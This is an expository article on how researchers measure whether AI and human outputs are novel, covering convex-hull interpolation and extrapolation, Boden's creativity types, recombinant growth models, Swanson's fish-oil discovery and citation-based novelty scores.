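# Measuring Whether AI Outputs Interpolate or Recombine in New Ways

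## What it means for an output to be new

Novelty measurement quantifies how far a document, invention or idea departs from what came before it. Patent examiners make a similar assessment by judgement. They compare an application with the prior art, meaning everything published earlier that bears on it, and refuse a patent for anything already known or obvious to a skilled practitioner. Economists and specialists in scientometrics (the quantitative study of science) have spent decades trying to measure novelty by computation across millions of patents and papers. Some now apply their measures to the output of large language models, which generate text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of training text.

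The measures bear on a dispute over whether a model that writes a research idea or a proof does anything more than rearrange its training data. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, gives a mechanism for the sceptical view. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to common sequences, so rare patterns count as noise, and the outputs cluster more tightly around the average than human writing does. People who disagree with the sceptics point to results such as the proofs of open conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026. Ghafouri accepts neither side entirely, and argues that standardised AI text can also help people carry ideas from one field into another, provided they treat it as raw material and do not simply defer to it.

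A number could settle part of this. But a novelty score is a comparison, and the two camps often have different comparisons in mind.

### New compared with what

An output is new only relative to a reference corpus, the earlier material someone checks it against. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, surveyed 37 publications and concluded that almost every measure gauges local novelty, because no knowledge base covers every discipline and period. A biologist who checks a paper against biology journals may find its method new even though statisticians have used it for decades.

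An AI output can be new relative to the world's published record of papers, patents, books and web pages, or relative to the training data of the model that produced it. The two overlap heavily, but neither contains the other. Training data includes nothing written after the model's training cutoff, and it misses much that exists only on paper or behind a paywall. It can also include unpublished material, such as private code or users' conversations. An output can therefore be new relative to both, to only the published record, to only the training data, or to neither.

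An output may be new to both corpora. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, cite a formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived. The model simplified a set of expressions, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a general formula, which another version of the model later proved.

An output can be new relative to a model's training data even if people already know it. For example, if a model's training data ends in June, and in September it proposes a method that a laboratory published in August, it has found a method that could not have come from its training data. In the 1980s, Pat Langley and colleagues wrote programs that rediscovered scientific generalisations people had first found centuries earlier.

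An output can also look new when the model has only reproduced it from its training data. Suppose a company trains a model on its customers' unpublished laboratory notes, and the model later suggests an experiment that one of those notes describes. A search of the literature will turn up nothing, so the suggestion will look like an invention.

An output may be new to neither, as when someone asks for a research idea and gets a well-known paper's method in different words.

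The confusion causes problems in the two middle cases. Generalization means success on cases that were not in a model's training data, so the rediscovered method is good evidence of it, though no journal would publish the result. The recalled experiment might be publishable, but it is no evidence of generalization. Agents, which run a language model in a loop and let it use tools, add a further complication. As Franceschelli and Musolesi describe, many of them write their own search queries and feed the results into the next prompt, so they can copy from a document that was not in their training data. A fair comparison for an agent therefore has to include whatever it read during the task.

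### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes a related distinction in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), which defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is H-creative (historically creative) if it is also new in history. P-creativity corresponds loosely to newness against the training data, and H-creativity to newness against the world's record. Boden's scheme has no place for the recalled laboratory note, because somebody had the idea but never published it.

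Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of the rules that define it. For example, chemists assumed that every organic molecule was a string of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped this rule and proposed that benzene was a ring, which made the field of aromatic chemistry conceivable.

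Boden admits that the border between exploring a space and transforming it is blurry. Even a trivial rule change permits structures that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or deep.

Franceschelli and Musolesi apply this typology to language-model agents and argue that agents are capable of combination and exploration but not transformation. They describe agents as reaching results by interpolation, which means searching between the seen examples, or by extrapolation, which means searching beyond them. (In the stricter geometric definition, an interpolated point lies inside the smallest convex region that encloses the examples.) They argue that agents lack "hyperpolation", which means moving outside the dimensions of the examples. A language model samples from a probability distribution over human text, and even a new tool that an agent writes for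 itself comes from that same distribution.

The conclusion does not obviously follow. A distribution learned from human text can give some probability to a sentence no human has written, including one that drops a rule, and Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that further training might push a model away from the human pattern. They also call testing for transformational creativity an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, so their negative claim is about as hard to check as a positive one. Their newest example is the GPT-5.2 formula, and AI systems proved much more famous conjectures later in 2026.

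### Why "only recombination" is a weak objection

Many economists who study innovation think it consists of recombination, so they would find the word "only" strange in the sceptic's usual complaint that a model only recombines.

The idea of recombination goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934). Schumpeter described production as combining materials and forces, and economic development as carrying out new combinations: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, or a new way of organising an industry. If a business could reach the new combination from the old one through continuous small adjustments, he allowed that there might be growth but did not call it development. However many mail coaches one adds, he wrote, "you will never get a railway". Recombination for Schumpeter therefore included leaps to things, such as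 the railway, that do not lie between existing ones in any ordinary sense.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth as a process in which researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural station cross-pollinates plant varieties to get better ones. Weitzman's example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as a lamp filament before one worked. Each successful idea then becomes an ingredient for later ones, as the light bulb did for the headlight.

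*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation, gives an example of how quickly possible combinations of ideas multiply. A stock of 100 ideas makes 4,950 distinct pairs. If 1 percent of pairs turn out to be useful, researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and those yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks modest at first, but there are 1.6 million pairs to test by the fifth period and 153 million by the sixth. At a million dollars per test, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests. Weitzman's main conclusion was that, from then on, progress is limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, and hardly at all by the number of potential ideas.

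A later model, in Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), separates how new a recipe is from how good it is. Each recipe can include or leave out any of *N* ingredients, which gives 2^*N* possible recipes, and the value of each is an independent draw from a probability distribution. Many of these recipes may be bad. Jones repeats a remark, attributed to the economist George Akerlof in seminar lore, that most combinations may be "like chicken ice cream". If values follow an exponential distribution, the value of the best of *K* recipes grows only with the logarithm of *K*, so one extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes but raises the best value by a roughly constant amount.

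*Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) used patents to study what happens when inventors try unfamiliar components and combinations. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025), Fleming treated a patent's technology subclasses as its components, counted a combination as more novel the less it had appeared in the inventor's previous patents, and measured usefulness by citations from later patents. New combinations drew fewer citations on average, but their results varied more, with more outright failures and more breakthroughs. Citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, but if the pattern holds, a score that rewards rare combinations selects inventions that are less useful on average than conventional ones, with more at both extremes.

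Boden had reached much the same view through work on AI. A computer can easily combine stored concepts "until kingdom come", but it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are worth having. Macbeth's image of sleep knitting up a ravelled sleeve works because readers know that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them, and that sleep soothes a worried mind. Programs of 2009 had no comparable store of everyday knowledge, so Boden rated combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a machine, although it is the easiest for people. Language models have since been trained on something close to the whole web, which is probably why Franceschelli and Musolesi now list combination among the things agents can do.

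### Scores at publication and scores that wait

Researchers also differ over when a score becomes available. Ke and colleagues treat novelty as an ex ante property because it depends on whether a paper combines existing ideas in a new way, which is settled once the paper is written. Impact is ex post, since it depends on what other people later make of the paper. Impact can come long after novelty. Gregor Mendel worked out the principles of heredity in the 1860s, but biologists didn't take them up until more than three decades later. Ke and colleagues also cite findings that highly novel papers tend to do no better than others in the first years after publication but are more likely to become highly cited in the long run.

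Ex ante measures of novelty need only the document and a reference corpus. Anyone can check on the day of publication whether a paper cites an unusual pair of sources, or how far its text is from earlier texts. The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its references or together with them, so it needs years of citations. An idea that a model produced last week has no such score, and will never have one if nobody publishes it. Most novelty scores for AI output are therefore ex ante, and they cannot show that the idea mattered to anyone.

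Zhao and Zhang note that authors often use "novelty", "originality", "innovation" and "breakthrough" interchangeably, though the words mean different things. Novelty concerns only how a contribution differs from existing knowledge. Originality, as Zhao and Zhang use the term, also implies that the work stimulates further research, and a breakthrough must have a major effect.

Whether a novelty score measures the concept it is named after is a question of construct validity. Suppose a program draws two terms at random from a medical dictionary and prints them as a research idea. The pair may well never have appeared in print, so a score that counts unseen pairs will be high. That score is a valid measure of unseen pairs but not of creativity, because on Boden's definition a creative idea must also be valuable. It is even less valid as evidence of generalization, since the program has not learned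 anything from which it could generalize.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

A good test case for a novelty score would be an idea that was assembled entirely from published parts and later checked independently. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, supplied one in 1986. He proposed that fish oil in the diet might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp down in the cold. He had run no experiment and based the idea on two sets of papers. Those on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous and their platelets prone to clump, and those on fish oil reported that it reduced both problems. The two literatures did not cite each other, and nobody had published the inference.

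*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the method using three concepts: a disease *C*, a possible treatment *A*, and a factor *B* that connects them, here the state of the blood. One literature links *A* to *B* and another links *B* to *C*, but no article links *A* to *C*. Swanson called what lies in such gaps "undiscovered public knowledge". In Boden's terms the proposal was combinational, and it was new to the published record even though all its premises had already been published.

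Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College then ran a trial, randomly assigning 32 patients to fish-oil capsules or an olive-oil placebo. In the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before an attack set in rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks of fish oil. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, five of the eleven on fish oil who had attacks when tested at the start had none at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was secondary to another illness had no delay. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early report of the trial as support for his thesis that unconnected literatures can hold new knowledge. The support is modest,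 since the trial was small and its p-values were 0.04 and 0.05, but most novel combinations get less.

Bekhuis found that developers of literature-mining systems routinely tested their software by checking whether it could reproduce Swanson's findings, because the only other agreed criterion was expert opinion. But Swanson's fish oil proposal has now been in print for forty years, so a language model that suggests fish oil for Raynaud's today is almost certainly repeating something from its training data. One way around this, which Bekhuis suggested, is to mine the literature only up to a chosen date and check whether a system recovers later discoveries.

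Some scoring methods would have ranked Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's far down the list. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automated search that started from Raynaud's and ranked other concepts by how many intermediate links they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th under a second formula that used a statistical measure of association. The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because the ranking mixed partners already known with ones that were only implied, and Swanson had not searched in this open-ended way himself.

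## Interpolation and extrapolation as geometry

Swanson's fish-oil proposal joined two literatures, so one could loosely say the idea lay between them. Machine learning researchers take a precise definition of "between" from geometry, and much of the argument over whether models interpolate depends on it.

Each patient in a drug trial can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with age on the horizontal axis and dose on the vertical axis. The convex hull of the dots is the region enclosed by a rubber band pulled tight around them, including the band itself. Predicting the drug's effect on a new patient is interpolation if that patient's dot falls within the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

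The same rule works for any number of measurements. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) notes that a computer can check this quickly by looking for such weights, without working out the shape of the hull.

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" were in use before the hull definition. In the 1940s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener used "extrapolation" for predicting a series' future from its past, and "interpolation" for estimating its values between observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted the hull definition after finding no definition of either term in the machine learning literature.

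### How many samples it takes

Each measurement adds a dimension, so a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is one point in a space of 784 dimensions. A new point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction. A few hundred training examples cover most directions in two dimensions, but 100 dimensions have so many directions that a new point is almost always the most extreme in at least one.

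Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) centre their argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* on whether a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem of Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As the paper states it, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* samples, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13 samples, while the largest training set in their experiments had a million images.

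That figure is far too low. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes*, give the proven thresholds for this question. For a ball the number is about *d*^(*d*/2), which is 10^100 when *d* is 100. For a cube it is about 2.14^*d*, or 10^33 for the same *d*. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give a sharper formula for the ball, which implies that a new point has even odds of landing inside the hull after roughly 10^93 samples. The formula that Balestriero and colleagues quote appears instead to give the number of points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the rest.

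The correction strengthens their conclusion. Language models train on trillions of words, so 10^13 seems almost reachable, but 10^33 does not. The result also depends heavily on the shape of the data, since the ball and the cube differ by more than sixty orders of magnitude, and nobody knows what shape the set of all sensible texts has.

Balestriero and colleagues also simulated data on a winding one-dimensional curve through a larger space, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in that space. When the data lay on a flat four-dimensional sheet, adding dimensions to the surrounding space made no difference. The dimension that matters for the hull is therefore that of the smallest flat space containing all the data, even if the data follow a simple curve within it.

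### The tests on images

They then turned to real images, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They cropped or shrank the images to a chosen number of pixels and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. That share dropped exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and was close to zero well before the images reached full size.

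A trained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together, and interpolation might happen there rather than in the raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with embeddings of 512 numbers, using 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers picked at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the training hull, for embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet and for an untrained random projection, which mixes the pixels with random weights.

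| Images | Embedding | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

When the trained network represents each image with 10 numbers, 90 percent of ImageNet test images fall inside the hull (interpolation). When the same network uses 30 numbers, 99 percent of the same images fall outside it (extrapolation). A better embedding doesn't reliably bring test images inside the hull. With 30 numbers per image, the random projection puts more of the CIFAR and ImageNet images inside than the trained network does.

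Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current networks are nearly always extrapolating and that, since they perform so well, extrapolation is no sign of poor generalization. Hull membership therefore does not distinguish a network's correct answers from its mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* had made a similar observation a year earlier, with an example in only two dimensions. If the data lie on a circle, every new point falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, however many there are, unless it exactly repeats one.

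Two papers have since applied this definition to language models and reached opposite conclusions. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) adopts the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues and argues that chatbots can depart from the facts in their training data because they extrapolate. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) uses the same hull but holds that language models cannot extrapolate. It predicts catastrophic failure on any task outside the hull, and uses this to explain why a model failed to generate data for an electrical short-circuit experiment. But in a space with as many dimensions as a language model's embeddings, nearly every prompt is outside the hull, including the ones the model handles well, so being outside the hull cannot explain why the short-circuit task was hard.

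### Changing the coordinates

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. His simplest example has two neurons that respond to a single quantity, such as the angle of a line. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own preferred angle and less on either side. Suppose the training data are two angles and the test data are the angles between them. Measured as angles, every test case is an interpolation. But if the response of one neuron is plotted against the other's, the angles trace a curve, and the convex hull of the two training points is the straight segment joining them. Every test case lies off that segment, so it counts as an extrapolation.

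He then looked for the equivalent of the angle inside real image classifiers. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the activities of the 128 neurons in each classifier's last layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. With only 4 or 8 numbers, the classifier was about as accurate using the reconstruction as using the original activities. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull, and the more accurate classifiers needed fewer numbers.

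Balestriero and colleagues warned that such compression can hide which points lie outside the hull of the others. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, and the same holds in 8 or more dimensions. But when they flattened the corners of high-dimensional cubes into two dimensions with eight popular methods, each method made many corners look as if they lay among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's results partly answer this concern, because his classifiers still worked after the compression, so whatever the autoencoder discarded mattered little for the task. However, in four dimensions, tens of thousands of training points enclose nearly everything, so right and wrong answers are both interpolations. Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relation between a classifier's accuracy and the share of its test images inside the hull.

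Between these extremes, Yousefzadeh's *Over-parameterization* (2022) found test images outside the hull in a learned 64-dimensional space. Images close together in pixel space could be far apart in the learned space, and vice versa.

### Distance and density

If being inside or outside the hull is so uninformative, one could instead measure how far a new case is from the training data. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), Yousefzadeh had found that CIFAR test images lay outside the hull by about 27 percent of its diameter. He argued that the network learns its category boundaries inside the hull and extends them only a modest distance to reach the test images.

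Distance to individual training examples worked better for Bonnasse-Gahot. The closer a test image was to the training set, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this pattern was stronger in the better networks. He interprets this as a looser kind of interpolation, in which the best networks improve by arranging images so that new ones are close to familiar ones. This is decent evidence, but it comes from small networks classifying digits and thumbnail photographs.

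Many researchers prefer to measure distance from the data manifold, the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which natural data are thought to lie. Similarly, mobile phones occupy three-dimensional space, but nearly all of them are on the surface of the Earth. By this measure, an output on the manifold and near other examples would be routine, and one far from the manifold would be strange. However, researchers have to estimate the manifold, and two estimates can give different distances for the same point.

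For language models, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) replaces the hull with the set of word sequences a model saw in training. Models of a given type that all match the training data perfectly may still give different predictions on a sequence at some distance from that data. The largest disagreement among all such models is the "extrapolation uncertainty" at that distance. The training data determine the answer to a new case if all the models agree on it, but if they disagree widely, a correct answer depends partly on luck or on the model's design. This measure is closer to what people mean by a risky extrapolation, but it still requires a distance between texts. For ideas, the usual choice is semantic novelty, the distance to the nearest match in an embedding space.

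Density is another option. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull, near many training examples, than on one inside the hull with hardly any nearby. A language model estimates how probable each text is, so one could in principle look for outputs to which it gives a low probability, but gibberish also gets a low probability. Density also depends on the units. Doubling the length of one axis halves every density, and uneven stretching can change the ranking of points by density.

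### Hassabis's three levels

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, uses the same words to rank creativity. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, report that he set out three levels at a 2023 panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. He often illustrates the higher levels with the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake, and Hassabis counts that as extrapolation. Invention would be coming up with a game as good as Go. He has also proposed testing whether a model given no information from after 1911 can find general relativity.

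The levels match many people's sense of what is impressive, but they are not based on geometry. AlphaGo's move was ordinary in the sense that it was one of at most 361 points on a board, but it was extraordinary compared with the strategies that professionals used. Whether it counts as extrapolation depends on whether one describes the game in moves or in strategies, much as the answer for Bonnasse-Gahot's test cases depended on whether one used angles or neurons.

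### Ord's hyperpolation

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to define the top level in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), which keeps the convex hull and adds the affine hull, the whole flat space that the data points span. If all the examples lie along a line drawn on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the segment between the outermost examples and the affine hull is the infinite line through them. Interpolation stays within the segment, extrapolation continues along the line beyond it, and hyperpolation moves off the line to other parts of the sheet. Franceschelli and Musolesi use Ord's term "hyperpolation" for what they think agents lack.

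Leaving the line need not be pure guesswork, even though no example varies in the new direction, as Ord's best example shows. Suppose scientists measure a wavy curve and find that it follows cos(√(*x*² + 400)). The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with *y*² gives the cosine of the distance from a central point, which describes circular ripples on a pond. The original curve is a slice through the ripples 20 units from the centre. The full surface is simpler than the slice, which is a reason to believe in the surface.

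However, hyperpolation, like hull membership, depends on how the number of examples compares with the number of dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 500 examples span at most 499, so nearly every new point is a hyperpolation. With 2,000 examples, each with a little random noise, the data span the whole space and hyperpolation becomes impossible. Ord's formal definition requires the data to have exactly zero thickness in the new direction, though he wonders whether this matters in practice. He suggests a version for curved surfaces, which would avoid this problem but require deciding what the surface is.

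In his examples, too, someone has already supplied the extra dimension. The physicist with the wavy curve knows that ponds have a second direction. A person who invents writing or a new branch of mathematics has to find the new dimension, and the definition includes no method for doing so.

Ord also describes machines that do hyperpolate. Some video generators take a single photograph and predict the next few seconds, which extends it into a time dimension that a still image lacks. They can do this because they trained on many films. The output is a hyperpolation relative to the photograph, though Ord says it is presumably mostly interpolation and extrapolation relative to the films.

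In September 2024, he suspected that language models and similar systems were poor at this, and gave as suggestive evidence that none seemed to have produced new results in mathematics or science. AI systems have since proved open conjectures, so that evidence no longer holds, but nobody has shown that any of the proofs is a hyperpolation in his sense.

Ord's own account of evolution gives a reason to doubt the wider claim. Genes are a digital code, and random changes to the code can easily specify an animal unlike any before it. The hard part is testing whether the new animal is any good, which the environment does. Human language is a similar code. Ord remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible. If so, a system that recombines old words can leave the space of old ideas, provided something can test the results, such as an experiment or a program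 that checks proofs.

### A model where "between" is well defined

The distinction is useful in economics, where a theorist can choose the space. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) places all possible questions on a line. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, and uncertainty grows with distance from a question that science has already answered. If the effects of a drug at 10 and 50 milligrams are known, estimating the effect at 30 is interpolation and estimating it at 100 is extrapolation.

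The answers follow a Brownian motion, a path that wanders at random. In a gap of width *X* between two known answers, the variance of the best guess at distance *d* from one end is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which peaks at *X*/4 in the middle. People act on a guess only if its variance is below some tolerance *q*. Gans then adds an AI that perfectly answers every question between two known points if they are at most *X_A* apart. The AI does not help with questions beyond the last known point.

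Scientists choose how far past the frontier to make the next discovery. Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* is worth *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), because guesses in the new gap are imperfect. With AI, it is worth the full *d* as long as the gap is within the AI's reach. If *q* is 10 and research costs almost nothing, a scientist without AI goes 30 units out, for a value of 15. If the AI can bridge gaps of 10, using it is worth only 10, so the scientist ignores it. If it can bridge 20, the scientist goes 20 units out for a value of 20, and the research becomes less novel. The scientist goes further than without AI only if the AI can bridge more than 30. When research is expensive enough, there is no reach at which AI makes research less novel.

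So a tool that only interpolates can push scientists towards either safer or more adventurous work, depending on its reach. Gans assumes that AI is such a tool, citing what he calls the prevailing view, so his model is not evidence that it is. Interpolation is harder to define for his example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Chains of amino acids don't come in order as doses do, so it is unclear which proteins lie "between" two others.

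### What would test Chollet's view

The best-known defender of the view that language models interpolate is François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and the ARC puzzles for testing AI. Balestriero's theorem does not refute him, because his claim was never about the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot describes Chollet's idea as local generalization: accuracy does not collapse at the edge of the hull, and a model can still fail on a point inside it that is far from every example. Budd and Scarfe summarise his wider scheme, which runs from local generalization, within one task, through broad generalization, across related tasks, and finally to extreme generalization, on entirely new tasks. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, which a system shows by putting together a new program for a problem it has never seen.

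Bonnasse-Gahot's results support the local part as a description of small image classifiers. To test it on a large language model, researchers would have to choose the space before looking at the outputs and specify whether its points are texts, ideas or the steps of an argument. This choice matters because a proof can consist entirely of familiar steps and still reach a theorem nobody expected. They would also need the training data, or a good substitute, to measure how far an output is from it. Finally, they would have to name a distance beyond which the model should fail. Otherwise, a defender could always explain a surprising success by saying that the model must have interpolated in some space nobody has found yet.

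Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the debate over interpolation as a proxy for a debate over understanding. In his account, a system understands something, to a degree, when it has an internal model that captures a real regularity more compactly than a list of cases and makes reliable predictions from it. That suggests testing on inputs where a rule and a smooth fit to the examples give different answers. Near the training data their answers are almost the same, so success there doesn't show which one the model has learned. A model that has seen only sums of numbers up to three digits has few similar examples to copy from when it adds ten-digit numbers. If it gets many of these right in a row, it has probably learned to carry.

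## Unusual combinations of sources

Geometric measures need a space to define what lies between two points. Researchers who study recombination don't need one, because they count how often people have combined two things before. For scientific papers, these things are usually the journals in the reference list. Each journal stands for a body of knowledge, so a paper that cites two journals has, roughly, drawn on both.

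### The z-score

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) built the standard version of this measure from 17.9 million articles in the Web of Science, a citation database. They recorded the two journals for every pair of references in a paper's list, then totaled each journal pair across all papers from the same year to get its observed count. The database covered 15,613 journals, so there were about 122 million possible pairs.

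A raw count mostly reflects how big the journals are. Two giant journals will meet in many reference lists even if their subjects have little in common. Uzzi and colleagues therefore compared each count with chance by having a computer shuffle the citations. If paper A cites X and paper B cites Y, a swap makes A cite Y and B cite X. After enough swaps the reference lists are random, but every paper still has the same number of references, receives the same number of citations, and keeps the same spread of years in both. Repeating the shuffle gives a range of counts for each journal pair, and the score is

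*z* = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

A score above zero means that researchers cite the two journals together more often than chance predicts, while a score below zero marks an atypical combination. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with many references has many pairs of references, so Uzzi and colleagues summarized the pairs' scores with two numbers. The median describes the bulk of the paper's combinations, and they called a high median "conventionality." The 10th percentile describes its more unusual combinations, and they said a paper had "tail novelty" if this number was below zero.

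Suppose a paper on woven heart patches has seven references, six to different heart journals and one to a textile engineering journal. These make 21 pairs, of which 15 join two heart journals and six join a heart journal to the textile journal. Suppose also that researchers that year cited each pair of heart journals together 800 times, while the shuffles averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Then *z* for each of these pairs is (800 − 100)/10 = 70. If researchers cited the textile journal with each heart journal 60 times, and the shuffles had the same average and standard deviation, *z* for those pairs is −4. With the 21 scores in order, the median (the eleventh) is 70 and the 10th percentile (the third lowest) is −4, so the paper is highly conventional and also has tail novelty.

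A single reference produced that result, but it would not have done so in a longer list. In a bibliography of 40 references, one outsider appears in only 39 of the 780 pairs, or 5 percent, so the 10th percentile would still be 70. It would take three outsiders to bring it below zero. Anyone comparing AI papers with human ones on this score should check that their bibliographies are about the same length.

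### Mostly conventional, with a few surprises

Most science was very conventional. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median *z* above 99.5, and only 2.67 percent had a median below zero. Even the 10th-percentile *z* was above zero for about 59 percent of papers. A model whose papers nearly all scored as conventional would therefore look much like most scientists on this measure.

Uzzi and colleagues then asked which papers became hits, meaning the 5 percent with the most citations eight years after publication. Of the papers that combined high conventionality with tail novelty, 9.11 percent were hits, compared with 5.82 percent of those with high conventionality alone, 5.33 percent of those with tail novelty alone, and 2.05 percent of those with neither. Papers with both were also the rarest, at 6.7 percent of the total. Uzzi and colleagues found the pattern across 243 fields, and impact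 peaked when a paper was more conventional than 85 to 95 percent of the others. They compare this with Isaac Newton, who developed his laws of gravitation with his new calculus but presented them in accepted geometry.

Tail novelty, meaning some unusual pairs of references, appeared in 49.7 percent of papers with three or more authors and 36.1 percent of single-author papers. The bulk of the references in papers by teams was no less conventional.

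Ke and colleagues repeated the calculation on a larger database, almost 38 million papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph, and again found that the mixture had the highest hit rate, though at 7.85 percent for the 1990s. The rate fell from 9.08 percent in the 1960s to 7.37 percent in the 2000s. They also found that the same body of work can rank quite differently on the two numbers. Brazil produced more than its share of papers with tail novelty but far less than its share of papers with the mixture, and Singapore did the reverse.

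These are correlations, and they come from papers that someone thought worth writing and a journal accepted. An unusual pair of sources in a model's output may not have been through any such selection.

### Commonness and first-time pairs

You-Na Lee, John Walsh and Jian Wang (2015) replaced the shuffling with a formula. In a given year, let *N* be the number of journal pairs in all reference lists, *N_i* the number that include journal *i*, *N_j* the number that include journal *j*, and *N_ij* the number that join the two. Then

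commonness = (*N_ij* × *N*) / (*N_i* × *N_j*)

A journal pair's commonness is its observed count divided by the count expected if journals were paired at random. In the heart-patch example, suppose each journal appears in 10,000 of the year's million pairs. The expected count is again 100, so the textile pairs have a commonness of 0.6 and the heart pairs have a commonness of 8. A paper's novelty is the negative logarithm of the 10th-percentile commonness among its journal pairs, here −ln(0.6), or about 0.51.

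Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) counted only pairs that no earlier paper had made. They weighted each one by how dissimilar the two journals were:

novelty = sum over first-time pairs of (1 − cos_*ij*)

For each journal, Wang and colleagues listed how often other papers had cited it alongside each other journal in the preceding three years. The cosine measures how similar the two journals' lists are. It is near 1 if the lists are similar and 0 if they do not overlap. A first-time pair therefore adds little to the score if the journals are closely related and almost 1 if they come from distant fields.

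The three measures can disagree sharply. The last row of the table adds a pair of small journals that nobody has cited together before. By chance, they would almost never be cited together. If one shuffle out of ten produces the pair, its average count is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Pair | Times cited together | Expected by chance | *z* | Commonness | First-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
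| Two heart journals | 800 | 100 | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| Heart and textile journals | 60 | 100 | −4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two small, unrelated journals, first time | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 | 0.95 |

Only one combination in the table had never appeared before, so it is the only one that counts as new by the first-time measure. It counts as conventional by the z-score and commonness, because even one co-occurrence is more than chance predicts.

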